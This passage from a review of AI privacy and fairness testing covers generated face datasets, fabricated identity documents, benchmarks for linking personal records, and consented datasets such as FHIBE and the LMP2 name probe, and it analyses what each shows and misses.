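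Accuracy also varies between real benchmarks. According to the 2025 review, a model trained on the real photographs of CASIA-WebFace scores 99.5% on LFW and 90.1% on CPLFW. A generated dataset can therefore match the accuracy level of only some kinds of photograph. MorphFace's accuracy scores were within 1.5 points of those on CALFW and AgeDB-30 on average, but 5.1 points away from those on CPLFW. To find out how often a system will fail at its own gates, an airport still needs real pictures taken in similar conditions. Governments run tests on real images that they withhold from developers.

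### Differences between groups

Testing on real photographs can show that a system works worse for some groups, but seldom why. If the pictures of Black women in a dataset have poorer lighting, a system may make more errors on them because of the lighting alone.

In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) changed generated faces one attribute at a time. They made six versions of each of 100 starting faces: a man and a woman with White, Black and East Asian features. They then varied the head angle, lighting, expression or age of each version and tried to keep everything else the same. This gave 10,200 pictures, which they combined into 48,000 pairs.

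Turning a generated head can accidentally change who the person appears to be, so nine annotators judged whether each pair of images showed the same person. The team discarded the two highest and two lowest scores and used the average of the other five to decide. Including ratings of single images, the study collected 555,000 human annotations. Human judgments make its reference labels more trustworthy than labels taken from the generator, but they also make the method expensive to repeat.

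All three recognition models the team tested made the fewest errors on White faces. One did much worse on Black women when the head angle changed, and all three did worst on Black men when age changed. Head angle and expression affected the models more than lighting and age did.

The test covered a narrow range of conditions. Heads turned no more than 30 degrees to either side, far short of a profile, and light came from only four directions. Age and expression varied in five steps, and the team removed the backgrounds. Because only one attribute changed at a time, the test would miss errors that occur only when attributes combine, such as when an older person looks away in poor light.

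Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that changing one attribute sometimes changed others or left visible flaws. They don't know whether their annotators came from different parts of the world, which matters because people tend to recognise faces from their own group better. They also didn't compare the annotators' judgements with judgements of real people's photographs. Their results are therefore good evidence that these models treat the generated groups differently, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is for real people.

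Generators can also draw faces from some groups better than others. In *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision, a related fine-tuned model. Both models are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Viewers rated Realistic Vision's pictures of non-celebrities at 4.52 out of 5 for White faces and 4.39 for Indian faces, the lowest score. For celebrities, East Asian faces scored highest at 4.25 and Indian faces again scored lowest at 4.05.

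The gaps were larger when the researchers edited the pictures, for example by adding sunglasses or making the person older. Viewers judged 81% of the edits to pictures of Indian celebrities correct, but only 51% of those to pictures of White celebrities. Such a difference could make a recognition system look biased when the test pictures are at fault. Recognition was also less accurate on generated faces than on LFW for every group and dataset except Realistic Vision's pictures of White celebrities.

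Recognition models trained on generated faces offer indirect evidence of ethnic imbalance in the newer generators. In a test on real people reported in the 2025 review, a model trained on Vec2Face was 90.3% accurate on Caucasian faces and 84.2% on African ones. A model trained on the real faces in CASIA-WebFace scored 94.2% and 88.4%. The gap was about six points in both cases, so using generated faces had not removed it. The July 2026 comparison reports correlations only for whole datasets, so it doesn't show whether MorphFace and Vec2Face rank systems correctly for each ethnic group.

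### Real people among the generated faces

Most face generators learn from photographs of real people, and they sometimes reproduce one of those people's faces. Several learned from CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people that its makers gathered from the film database IMDb without asking the people pictured. A tester who uses the generated faces doesn't have to collect such photographs, but may still expose the people in them.

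Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, searched six generated datasets for people from the generators' training data. They used a face recognition model to compare every generated picture with every picture in the generator's training data, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs from each dataset. They ignored pictures without a face, pairs that didn't convince them, and children, whom both people and recognition models find hard to tell apart. They published as leaks only examples that several observers unanimously agreed on.

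The study found leaked faces in all six datasets. Some were near-copies of a photograph, while others appeared to show the same person in a different pose or light. DCFace's developers had already removed pictures that were too similar to the training data, but clear matches remained among the top 100 pairs. The study gives no leakage rate because nobody inspected the rest of the pictures.

It does report that almost every generated picture matched at least one training picture at a strict threshold, which allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons. But at that rate, comparing one new face with CASIA-WebFace's 494,414 photographs would give about 49 matches by chance, even if the person were in none of them.

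In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues confirmed the problem in October 2026. They tested nine generated datasets at a looser threshold of one false match in 1,000. Nearly every generated picture matched something in CASIA-WebFace and in WebFace4M, a larger collection of celebrity photographs, even when the generator had never used those collections. The result also depended heavily on the recognition model. When they compared HyperFace with another real dataset, one model flagged 0.3% of the pictures and another flagged 97.4%.

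Their alternative compares generated faces with the natural resemblance between strangers. For each generated face, they find the most similar real face. For each real face, they find the most similar face of a different real person. They average the similarities over five recognition models and calculate a score called Scaled Overlap:

SO = 100 · ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx

f_S(x) is the distribution of generated faces' similarities to their nearest real face, and F_R(x) is the share of real faces whose similarity to their nearest stranger is below x. The score is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen generated face is closer to its nearest real face than a randomly chosen real face is to its nearest stranger. A score of 50 means generated faces resemble real people as much as strangers resemble each other, and a higher score suggests leakage. The team calculates the score for single pictures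 and for identities, representing each identity by the average embedding of that person's pictures.

| Generated dataset | Real dataset | Score for identities | Score for single pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 93.3 | 53.7 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| DCFace | WebFace4M | 45.3 | 27.5 |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | 38.8 | 21.3 |
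| HyperFace | WebFace4M | 14.2 | 14.7 |

Only the first three datasets have identity scores above 50. SFace2 and IDNet are among the datasets that build their invented people from real people's labels. In CemiFace, five of the 55 pictures of each invented person were simply copies of a real photograph. Its identity score was still about 89 without the copies, so the other pictures also resembled real people too closely.

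A dataset that scores below 50 can still contain leaked faces, however. When the researchers added real photographs to HyperFace, the score rose in proportion to the share they added. If a dataset scores 20 and 1% of its pictures are replaced with copies that each score 100, the overall score rises only to 20.8. DCFace and IDiff-Face both score below 50, yet Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's observers found leaked faces in each. A tester therefore needs both the overall score and a search for the closest individual matches.

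Neither study tested MorphFace or Vec2Face, the two best substitutes for real benchmarks. The 2025 review compared both with CASIA-WebFace and found possible leakage in Vec2Face. Vec2Face's developers had already discarded the 0.4% of generated samples that overlapped. The closest matches in MorphFace involved malformed images.

A recognition model trained on generated faces may also reveal where those faces came from. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 models, each on a different generated dataset, and measured how clearly each model separated the people in every dataset. These measurements correctly identified the generated training set for all 11 models. They also identified a real dataset used by the generator in six cases. But seven of the 11 generators had used FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from Flickr, so always guessing FFHQ would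 have been right in seven cases.

A generated face that closely copies someone in the generator's training data can also spoil a naming test. The tester counts any name the chatbot gives for a generated face as a false identification, but the chatbot may have correctly recognised the real person. Publishing the picture with the answer would then expose them. To rule this out, the tester has to compare the faces with the generator's training photographs, which means obtaining the pictures of real people that the generated faces were meant to replace. Outsiders may be unable to do this for the many newer generators built on models such as Stable Diffusion, whose developers often don't disclose all their training data.

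## Fabricated identity documents and records

A photograph of a passport shows a face, a name, a date of birth and a document number together. Testers use pictures of documents to test whether a vision-language model copies out private details, links them to other records about the same person, or removes them when asked.

### Why real documents are hard to share

*Synthetic dataset of ID and Travel Documents* (Boned, Talarmain et al., 2024) says that nobody can publish a dataset of real identity documents because they contain personal information. Blacking out the details would remove the information the test needs. Researchers replace such details in hospital letters, but *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi et al., 2025) points out that authorities restrict tampering with legal documents. Medical forms contain health data, and a scan may show the patient's name in print, in handwriting and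 on a stamp, so anyone removing the name can easily miss a copy.

Even specialists have few real identity documents to work with. *IDTrust* (2024), a study of image quality, comes from a French laboratory whose private collection covers 17 types of French document. *IDSPACE* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that privacy rules leave two US government departments short of data for evaluating the identity-checking software that companies offer them.

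### How researchers make the substitutes

1. They obtain a blank design. Many start from specimen documents on Wikimedia Commons and erase the printed details, along with the word "specimen". Others draw their own.
2. They fill in an invented name, birth date and document number.
3. They add a portrait, which may be generated or come from a public collection of faces.
4. They either save the result as a digital image or print it on a plastic card and photograph or scan it.

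To study forgery, researchers make altered versions of fabricated identity documents by swapping the face, rewriting a line of text or copying a field from another card.

*MIDV-500* (Arlazarov, 2018) used public images of 50 document types, with one set of details for each. *MIDV-2020* (2021) took ten of those types and made 100 versions of each, with different faces, signatures and text. *IDNet* (2024), which is unrelated to the face dataset of that name, is far larger but has no printed cards. The table compares these with three other datasets: FantasyID, the one released with *IDSPACE*, and the training set for a 2025 competition described below.

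| Dataset | Size | Designs | Portraits | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDV-2020 | 1,000 documents | 10, from 10 countries | Generated | Printed, then filmed, scanned and photographed |
| IDNet | 837,060 images | 20, from 10 US states and 10 European countries | Generated | Digital only |
| IDSpace | 359,240 images | 10, from 10 European countries | Generated | Digital, half of them simulated scans, plus 500 simulated phone pictures |
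| FantasyID | 362 cards, 1,086 unaltered images | 13 invented designs in 10 languages | Real people | Printed, then captured with two phones and an office scanner |
| 2025 competition | 12,000 images | 155, from 24 countries | Public face datasets | Mostly printed and photographed |

The number of images says little about variety. IDSpace's 359,240 images come from 5,979 portraits and ten designs.

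Korshunov and colleagues chose real faces for FantasyID because generated ones might bias a forgery detector. In a privacy test, however, a chatbot that recognises the person on a FantasyID card may give their true name, and the tester would mark the answer wrong because the card shows a different name.

### Training on fabricated cards and testing on real ones

Most studies that use both fabricated and real documents are about detecting forgeries. *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) tested systems for detecting when someone shows the camera a photocopy, a screen or an altered card instead of a genuine one. The competing teams never saw the 23,851 test images, which were based on real cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. Teams could train only on a set of 12,000 fabricated images in one track, and on any data they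 had in the other.

Here, the equal error rate balances attacks accepted against genuine cards rejected.

| System | Training data | Equal error rate on the withheld cards |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | Fabricated cards | 16.5% |
| Dragons, the winning team | Fabricated cards | 11.3% |
| Idiap | Fabricated cards | 14.1% |
| Organisers' baseline | Private collection | 6.1% |
| Organisers' baseline | Private genuine cards, public attack images | 7.1% |
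| Idiap | Fabricated cards plus real European documents | 31.9% |
| InvestigAI | Three public collections, including IDNet | 34.6% |

The gap between the fabricated and private collections is wider at stricter settings. When systems could let through only 1% of attacks, Dragons' system rejected 61% of genuine cards, while the baseline trained on the private collection rejected 24%.

Fabrication is not the only possible cause, because the private collection had 28 times as many training images as the fabricated one and the organisers used a different kind of network with it. The two private-data baselines in the table are easier to compare. Replacing the private attack images with public ones raised the error by only one percentage point, even though it more than halved the training set. Genuine cards therefore seem harder to replace than attack images.

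But adding real documents to the training data does not always help. When Idiap trained the same model again with about 54,000 additional images of real documents and attacks on them, mainly from Switzerland and its neighbours, the model's error more than doubled. The added images included eight times as many genuine documents as attacks, and none of the attacks were altered cards. The imbalance and the lack of altered cards may have contributed as much to the increase as the change of continent.

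Tapia and colleagues say Panama's cards were the hardest because the fabricated training set included no Panamanian cards. However, Panama was also the hardest country in the track where teams used their own data, so its cards, or the photographs of them, may be difficult whatever the training data.

### The same detectors on both kinds of card

That competition gives no error rates on fabricated test cards. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on both fabricated cards and real documents. Teams received FantasyID cards for training, some with swapped faces or rewritten text. The organisers then tested the systems on other FantasyID images and on a withheld set of 20,000 images of real documents, some of which they had altered. The table gives the F1 score (also called the F-measure) for the baseline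 and the six teams that beat it overall.

| System | FantasyID | Real documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| Hardik | 0.839 | 0.658 |
| Reagvis | 0.816 | 0.663 |
| Baseline | 0.807 | 0.662 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 |

The average falls from 0.86 to 0.71. The paper says every method did worse on the real documents, but its table shows that UAM-Biometrics did better. F1 also depends on the mix of genuine and forged images, so a different mix may explain some of the change.

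The rankings on FantasyID and on real documents hardly agree. UAM-Biometrics came last on FantasyID and first on real documents. The rank correlation is 0.04 over all seven systems and 0.66 without UAM-Biometrics. The table may make the agreement look worse than it is, because it leaves out most of the 26 teams and includes systems that did badly on FantasyID only if they did well on real documents. Still, a bank that chose its detector by FantasyID score would have picked Sunlight, which came third on real documents.

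Some of the drop probably comes from clues that exist only in the fabricated set. Sunlight's developers noticed that the unaltered FantasyID images had a JPEG quality of 95 and the forged ones a quality of 75, so a detector could score well by recognising compression. The team varied the compression during training to prevent this, but still had the largest drop of any team on real documents.

Detection also depended on the kind of forgery. Most teams detected rewritten text well on FantasyID. On the real documents, no team did better than chance when the organisers had fine-tuned the text generator and blended its output into the card. The organisers used a different blending method for the FantasyID forgeries, which may explain some of the difference in results between fabricated and real cards.

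### Tuning fabricated documents to match a target

Xie and colleagues tried to fabricate documents that get the same results from forgery detectors as the documents they imitate. Their software copies details from a few target documents into a template, then adjusts the fonts, colours, text positions and image quality. It keeps the settings that make the copies look most like the originals and get the same results from existing detectors.

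The team then made copies of other target documents and checked whether five detectors gave each copy the same verdict as its original. When the software adjusted only for visual similarity, as IDNet does, the verdicts matched 65% of the time on average. That is low, since a detector that judged every copy identically would match about half the time. When detectors guided the adjustment, the average was between 81% and 96%, depending on which detectors the team used. In a test with one detector, two target documents were enough to reach 81%.

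However, the targets came from MIDV-2020 and a set of forgeries based on it, so the experiment matched one set of fabricated documents to another and doesn't show that the method would work on real passports. If the method did work on them, a privacy tester with a few volunteers' documents could tune fabricated ones until a model read or redacted both kinds equally well.

### What carries over to privacy tests

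Forgery detectors often rely on tiny traces of editing, but a chatbot can copy out a name as long as the text is legible. The compression clue in FantasyID could therefore invalidate a forgery test without affecting a privacy test, so the error rates above don't show how often a model would leak a real passport holder's details.

Some causes of error probably carry over, because glare, tilted cards and unfamiliar layouts make text harder both to read and to redact. The poor agreement between rankings is also a reason not to choose a redaction tool by its results on fabricated cards alone.

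The forgery studies don't measure refusals. A chatbot might refuse to transcribe a French passport but readily read an identity card from a fictional country.

### Linking invented people across documents

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can combine records about the same person. The researchers invented 40 people and wrote a profile of each, checking that details such as the address matched across the person's records. They then used image generators and Photoshop to make ten images per person, including identity cards, medical reports and vehicle licences.

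In one kind of task, the model gets several images and a question that no single image answers. For example, to give the home address of a patient who had an examination on a certain date, the model has to find the name on the medical report, find the same name on a vehicle licence, and read the address there. In other tasks, the model has to match a written description to a picture or decide whether two images concern the same person.

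The main score counts a refusal as a failure. For six models, Sun and colleagues also report accuracy on only the questions that the model answered:

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Llama 4 | 84% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| QvQ-72B | 63% | 70% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

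These models are no longer current, but the table shows why a tester needs both scores. GPT-5 looks the least able to link records by the first score, but it is one of the two most able by the second, and only its refusals protect people. Its refusal rate rose with reasoning effort, from 30% of the questions at low effort to 50% at medium and 68% at high. It refused more often in Chinese than in English at medium effort, but more often in English at low effort.

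The 91% may overstate what GPT-5 could do if it never refused, because it didn't refuse at random. It scored 57.5% on questions about whether images showed the same person, but 1.2% on English questions that required inferring one private fact from another. Sun and colleagues attribute such low scores to safety training. If they are right, GPT-5 answered hardly any of the inference questions, and the 91% comes mostly from other tasks.

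Sun and colleagues did not run a matching test on real people's records, and they acknowledge that real evidence is noisier and less complete. They also linked each person's records through explicit identifiers such as names and faces, but in a real archive two patients may share a name, or one patient may appear under two surnames.

Only part of the benchmark is artificial. A separate set of tasks, on spotting and reading single details, takes about 80% of its images from public datasets. One of these, WIDER FACE, is a collection of photographs of real people, although the paper says the benchmark contains no real personal identifiers.

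### Fake details printed on images

Hospitals and companies also need to remove private text from pictures, such as a patient's name in the corner of a scan. In *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this. They took ordinary photographs and medical images and printed four to ten fake details on each, including names, phone numbers and disease names. The program that printed the text also recorded its position, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

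The team fine-tuned Kosmos-2.5, a model that reads text in images, to find the details and draw a box around each. A program then paints over the boxes. The team also tested the model on real photographs in which people had marked the private text:

| | Fake details on images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Names, F1 for the text | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Phone numbers, F1 for the text | 0.97 | 0.70 |
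| Names, average precision of the boxes | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Phone numbers, average precision of the boxes | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Chen and colleagues say that the model can also perform well on real data, but an F1 of 0.70 is poor for redaction. If everything the model marked was correct, that score would mean it found only 54% of the phone-number text. The paper gives recall for the fake details (98% for names and 99% for phone numbers) but not for the real photographs.

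The printed details are probably too easy. They lie flat on top of the image in one of six fonts, whereas a real name may be on a crumpled label or a distant sign. The real photographs also covered only two of the eight kinds of detail, so the drop for addresses or medical record numbers is unknown.

### Where fabricated documents differ from real ones

Fabricated documents have their own biases, in addition to those of generated portraits and fake-data libraries. Many share the same few templates. IDSpace uses the same ten countries as MIDV-2020, and Boned and colleagues made their forgeries from MIDV-2020's documents, so agreement between tests on these datasets is not independent confirmation. European countries and US states are also over-represented. Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026* (2026) includes seven Asian and African document types to address this imbalance. But its "genuine"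 documents are synthetic images or printed cards, so it can't show how well results transfer to real documents.

Fabricated identity documents often have backgrounds that are too clean. Sunlight's developers noted this in FantasyID, and the challenge's organisers attribute much of the performance drop on real documents to the move from clean images to hand-held photographs. Fonts also differ from those on real documents, because official fonts are often proprietary. Font style, font size and text colour were among the settings that seemed to matter most in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

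Specimen marks can distort test results whether or not researchers remove them. Erasing the word "specimen" leaves traces of editing in a supposedly genuine document, which is Korshunov and colleagues' main objection to the MIDV datasets. If the word stays, a chatbot may take the card for a harmless sample and read out details it would otherwise withhold, though none of these studies measures that effect.

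Fabricated documents often lack security features, sometimes deliberately. Xie and colleagues leave out working barcodes so that criminals can't use the documents. But on many real cards the barcode repeats the holder's name, address and birth date. A redaction tool that covers the printed text but leaves the barcode readable would pass a test on these fabricated cards, even though it would leak those details from a real card.

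## Volunteers who consent to be tested

Testers can learn what a released chatbot knows about real people, without investigating strangers, by asking for volunteers. They can't learn this from fabricated passports or planted faces. Volunteers can supply the correct answers, confirm whether the system's output is right, and say whether it bothers them. If they agree to a stated kind of testing, their records form a consented dataset.

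### What consent has to cover

The consent form for a privacy test has to state what the tester will try to infer about the volunteer, because the word "research" alone is too vague. Someone who gives their forum posts to a study of writing style has not agreed to let testers use a model to infer their religion or sexual orientation. The inference may also be about something the volunteer doesn't know, such as an early sign of illness, so the form should state whether volunteers will see the results.

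Volunteers also need to know which companies will receive their data. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) describes LMP2, a tool that lets people check what a language model associates with their name. It keeps their full answers in the browser but sends the model's provider their name and the first two characters of each answer. Participants explicitly agreed to this. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) adds that some readers mistook the shortened answers for a privacy measure, but they were shortened to make the test work with chat models.

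The form should also list what the tester will publish. A leakage rate reveals almost nothing about any one volunteer, but a public photograph or transcript lets strangers run tests that the volunteer never heard about. If a volunteer withdraws, the tester can delete their own copy of a record, but can't retrieve one that a stranger has downloaded or a provider has logged.

Finally, volunteers can't consent for other people. LMP2 lets them check what a model produces for the names of their parents, siblings, spouse and children, who haven't consented. Friends and colleagues also appear in photographs and interviews.

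### Ten thousand photographs with permission

Sony AI tried to meet these conditions for photographs. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. Outside vendors recruited the participants and had to pay them at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. The median payment was 12 times that minimum.

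Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a picture. Sony publishes more sensitive details, such as disability and pregnancy, only as totals. A second person who posed in a photograph also had to sign a form. An image generator painted over bystanders and items such as number plates and bank cards, and staff checked the results by hand. About 10% of the images needed this editing.

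*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists what participants learned before signing. The recruitment message had to warn them that strangers might misuse their pictures, for example in deepfakes or to impersonate them online. It also stated that Sony would not publish their names and that users of the dataset must not try to identify them. According to the datasheet, however, Sony can't guarantee anonymity.

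Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then removes their images, releases a new version of the dataset and emails every registered user asking them to delete the old one. Where possible, it replaces the withdrawn images with similar ones. Participants accept that withdrawal can't undo publications or software that others have already derived from their data. Sony can't verify that every user has deleted the old version.

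Anyone who downloads FHIBE must use it for evaluation. The only training its terms allow is for methods that detect or reduce bias.

Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. That comes to roughly $74 for each published image, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

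Even with this budget, consent was hard to verify. The team rejected 5,855 of the 28,703 submitted images for problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that people had sent in photographs of somebody else. Staff then searched the web for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 of them, or 3.5%. At the same rate, searching for the rest would turn up pictures of another 50 to 60 people, though some of the people found this way may well have submitted their own photographs. The team suspects that fair pay and higher rates for hard-to-recruit groups attracted some of the fraud.

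### What FHIBE found

Many of the systems Sony tested worked best for people who were under 30, had lighter skin, or had Asian ancestry, and worst for people who were over 50, had darker skin, or had African ancestry. The pattern varied considerably between systems and tasks.

Three face verification models, the kind used in face search, were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. With the help of the detailed labels, the team traced this to greater variation in these people's hairstyles.

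The team also tested BLIP-2, an older model that answers questions about pictures. When asked about a person's job, it sometimes answered "drug dealer" or "prostitute". When asked what crimes a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people with African or Asian ancestry. A false accusation can harm the person in the photograph even though it reveals nothing private.

Systems that detect people in pictures did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but better on people with lighter skin in FACET, a dataset scraped from the web. Xiang and colleagues found that pose and hidden body parts affected the results. For one detector, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant in FHIBE images that showed most of the body. So using photographs of consenting volunteers can change which group seems to be at a disadvantage, even when every label is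 correct.

### Why FHIBE is a poor test of privacy

Sony built FHIBE to measure fairness, and the dataset's terms of use prohibit the most direct privacy tests. Users may not try to identify anyone, so they can't test whether a chatbot can name the people in the pictures. They also may not use the images to predict sensitive traits such as ethnicity, religious belief or political opinion, which rules out most tests of attribute inference.

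Even if the terms allowed a naming test, the results would probably understate the risk, because Sony's screening removed the people a chatbot is most likely to recognise. These are people whose photographs are online, where the chatbot's developer may have collected them for training. As a sensible precaution against stolen pictures, Sony searched the web for such photographs and, if its automated check found even one, removed everything that the person had submitted.

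To protect participants, Sony painted over badges, letters, street numbers and computer screens in FHIBE's images, since any of these might let a model work out where someone lives or works. A model that ignores faces but reads street signs would therefore look safer on FHIBE than on ordinary holiday photographs.

A test of whether a chatbot can name people from photographs would need volunteers who already have pictures online under their own names and who agree to let the chatbot try to identify them. They would also have to provide photographs that have never been online.

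### Checking one's own name

LMP2, short for Language Model Privacy Probe, does something similar with names. Staufer and Morehouse recruited 303 residents of 19 EU countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person used the tool to test GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old:

1. The volunteer enters their full name, picks three of 50 features, such as eye colour or employer, and types in the true answers.
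2. The software takes the first two characters of each answer and adds 20 random two-character openings.
3. It puts each opening into as many as five sentences. For someone who lives in Porto, one sentence would give the person's name followed by "lives in Po". GPT-4o has to complete the last word.
4. The software ranks the completions, mainly by how often each appears. To reduce the effect of answers that the model would give about anybody, it also runs the sentences with "this person" in place of the name.
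5. The volunteer sees the top five answers and a confidence score, which is high when the completions agree. The volunteer then says whether the answers are right and whether they feel like a privacy violation.

GPT-4o's top answer was right 45% of the time. It reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 features:

| Feature | People who checked it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
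| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% |
| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62% |
| School or university attended | 10 | 60% |

Several of these results come from very few people. Two correct answers out of three give almost no information about accuracy on awards, and six out of ten on education is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

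### Famous people and invented names as controls

To check the method, the researchers also ran it on eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok-3, using the names of 100 public figures with extensive Wikipedia coverage and 100 invented names. They made the invented names by recombining common first names and surnames, then removing any that matched real people.

Public figures and invented people serve as comparisons for the volunteers. A model has probably seen the facts about the public figures many times. It has no facts to recall about the invented people, so any consistent answer about them has to come from the name itself or from the model's general tendencies. All eight models were more confident about the public figures than about the invented people, although the gap was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's confidence about the volunteers fell between the two.

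Confidence did not guarantee accuracy. Many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1", the North American dialling code, for phone number.

Dates of birth give the clearest sign of memorization. At least 83% of the birth dates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave for the public figures were correct, a rate that would be practically impossible to reach by guessing. GPT-4o got two out of 44 right for the volunteers.

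### Memory, inference or a common answer

A model can answer questions about a person accurately without having learned anything about that person. For the feature "number of people killed", the answer is zero for almost everyone. Most adults describe themselves as heterosexual, so a model that gave this answer for everyone would usually be right. Brown hair is common in much of Europe. A first name usually indicates a person's sex, and a Portuguese surname suggests a native language and perhaps a citizenship.

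The volunteers' results fit this explanation. GPT-4o's accuracy was 50% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% among those who thought it didn't. It was also no more accurate for people with rare names (46%) than for people with common ones (50%). If it had memorized information about individuals, it should have done better on rare names, because the people who have them are easier to tell apart.

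Staufer and Morehouse think that guessing common answers and using cues from names do not fully explain GPT-4o's accuracy. The model also did fairly well on people with less common traits, such as blue eyes, which a model that always answered "brown" would miss. It was right 61% of the time about facts that volunteers had seen or put online, compared with 32% for other facts.

The second comparison mixes different kinds of facts. People often said their sex and native language were online, but both are easy to infer from a name. Occupation is a better test of memorization. Of the 30 people who checked their occupation, 25 said it was online, but GPT-4o got only two right. The tool often cut answers down to one word, so the model may have lost credit for some correct job titles, but such a low score still makes it unlikely that the model had memorized facts about many of the volunteers.

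The result for blue eyes could also be due to a hint that the method gives the model. The random openings always contain a vowel, so "bl" can appear only if it comes from the volunteer's true answer. A model can complete "eye color is bl" with little or no knowledge of the person. The adjustment for "this person" may remove some of the hint's effect. The hint also isn't enough to produce the right answer for every feature, since GPT-4o was right about handedness for only one of 17 people. Repeating the test without the true opening would show how much the hint matters.

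The same hint may weaken the comparison with invented names. Invented people have no true answers to take letters from. If the tests on invented names used only random openings, the missing hint could explain some of the models' lower confidence about them.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer alone can't show whether the model memorized a record, inferred the fact or gave a common answer. They argue that attaching a claim to a named person can cause harm in any of these cases. That is a good reason to let people challenge such claims, but a developer still needs to know how the model produced the answer, because deleting someone's records from the training data doesn't stop the model from inferring the same fact.

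### What the volunteers wanted

When the researchers asked whether volunteers would want popular language models to "erase or correct any personal data they generate about you", 72% said yes. Many said the data belonged to them, and others worried about misuse or mistakes. Yet the volunteers considered only 4% of the outputs, and 5% of the correct ones, to be privacy violations.

Both answers can be sincere. Most people had checked harmless features, and someone who doesn't mind a model guessing their hair colour may still want the right to delete a guess about their health. But saying yes to more control in a survey takes no effort, so the 72% doesn't measure how many people would file a request.

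### Who volunteers and who stays away

In a separate survey, 155 EU residents said they would be most concerned if a model produced their phone number, home or medical conditions. When the 303 volunteers could choose what to test, only four picked their phone number and nine a medical condition. GPT-4o got none of these right, but zero out of nine for medical conditions is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. Because volunteers mostly tested features they were comfortable checking, the study provides little evidence about the ones that worried people most.

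The volunteers were 33 years old on average, 62% were men, and 89% were white. Each had completed at least 100 earlier tasks on Prolific. People who regularly answer strangers' questions for money may be more relaxed about their data than most people.

FHIBE has different gaps. It excluded children, vulnerable adults, people who failed a short English test, and residents of mainland China and the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Africa accounts for 45% of the images and Europe for 4%.

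Some people are unlikely to join either kind of study. A woman hiding from a violent former partner has good reason not to give a researcher her name, her face and a signed form. An anonymous whistleblower or someone without legal residence might also stay away. For these people, a single correct answer from a chatbot could be dangerous. They may be harder to find with a chatbot than the average volunteer because they are careful, or easier because a court case or a data breach has already exposed them. Researchers can't tell which is true from a study that leaves these people out, and recruiting more volunteers similar to those already in it wouldn't help.

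Volunteers also choose what to send. FHIBE's participants could submit old snapshots, but no picture could show more than two participants, and every picture had to show the main person's head clearly. As a result, people in FHIBE tend to be closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the picture than people in web photographs. On a measure of visual variety, FHIBE scored 70, compared with 86 to 151 for three web-scraped datasets and 29 and 42 for two other consented ones. Many of the systems Sony tested also did better on FHIBE than on web photographs.

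A person caught by accident in a stranger's photo may be half turned away at the edge of a crowd, so a test on volunteers' pictures will probably overstate how well a system can match that person's face. The test may also understate what the system can learn from other details in the scene, such as a shop sign or a companion's work badge.

### When consent outlasts anonymity

Even people who agree to publication can lose protection they expected to keep. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) released transcripts of interviews its AI had conducted with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. The company recruited them through crowdworker platforms and says all of them gave informed consent to research use and public release. It also removed some identifying details.

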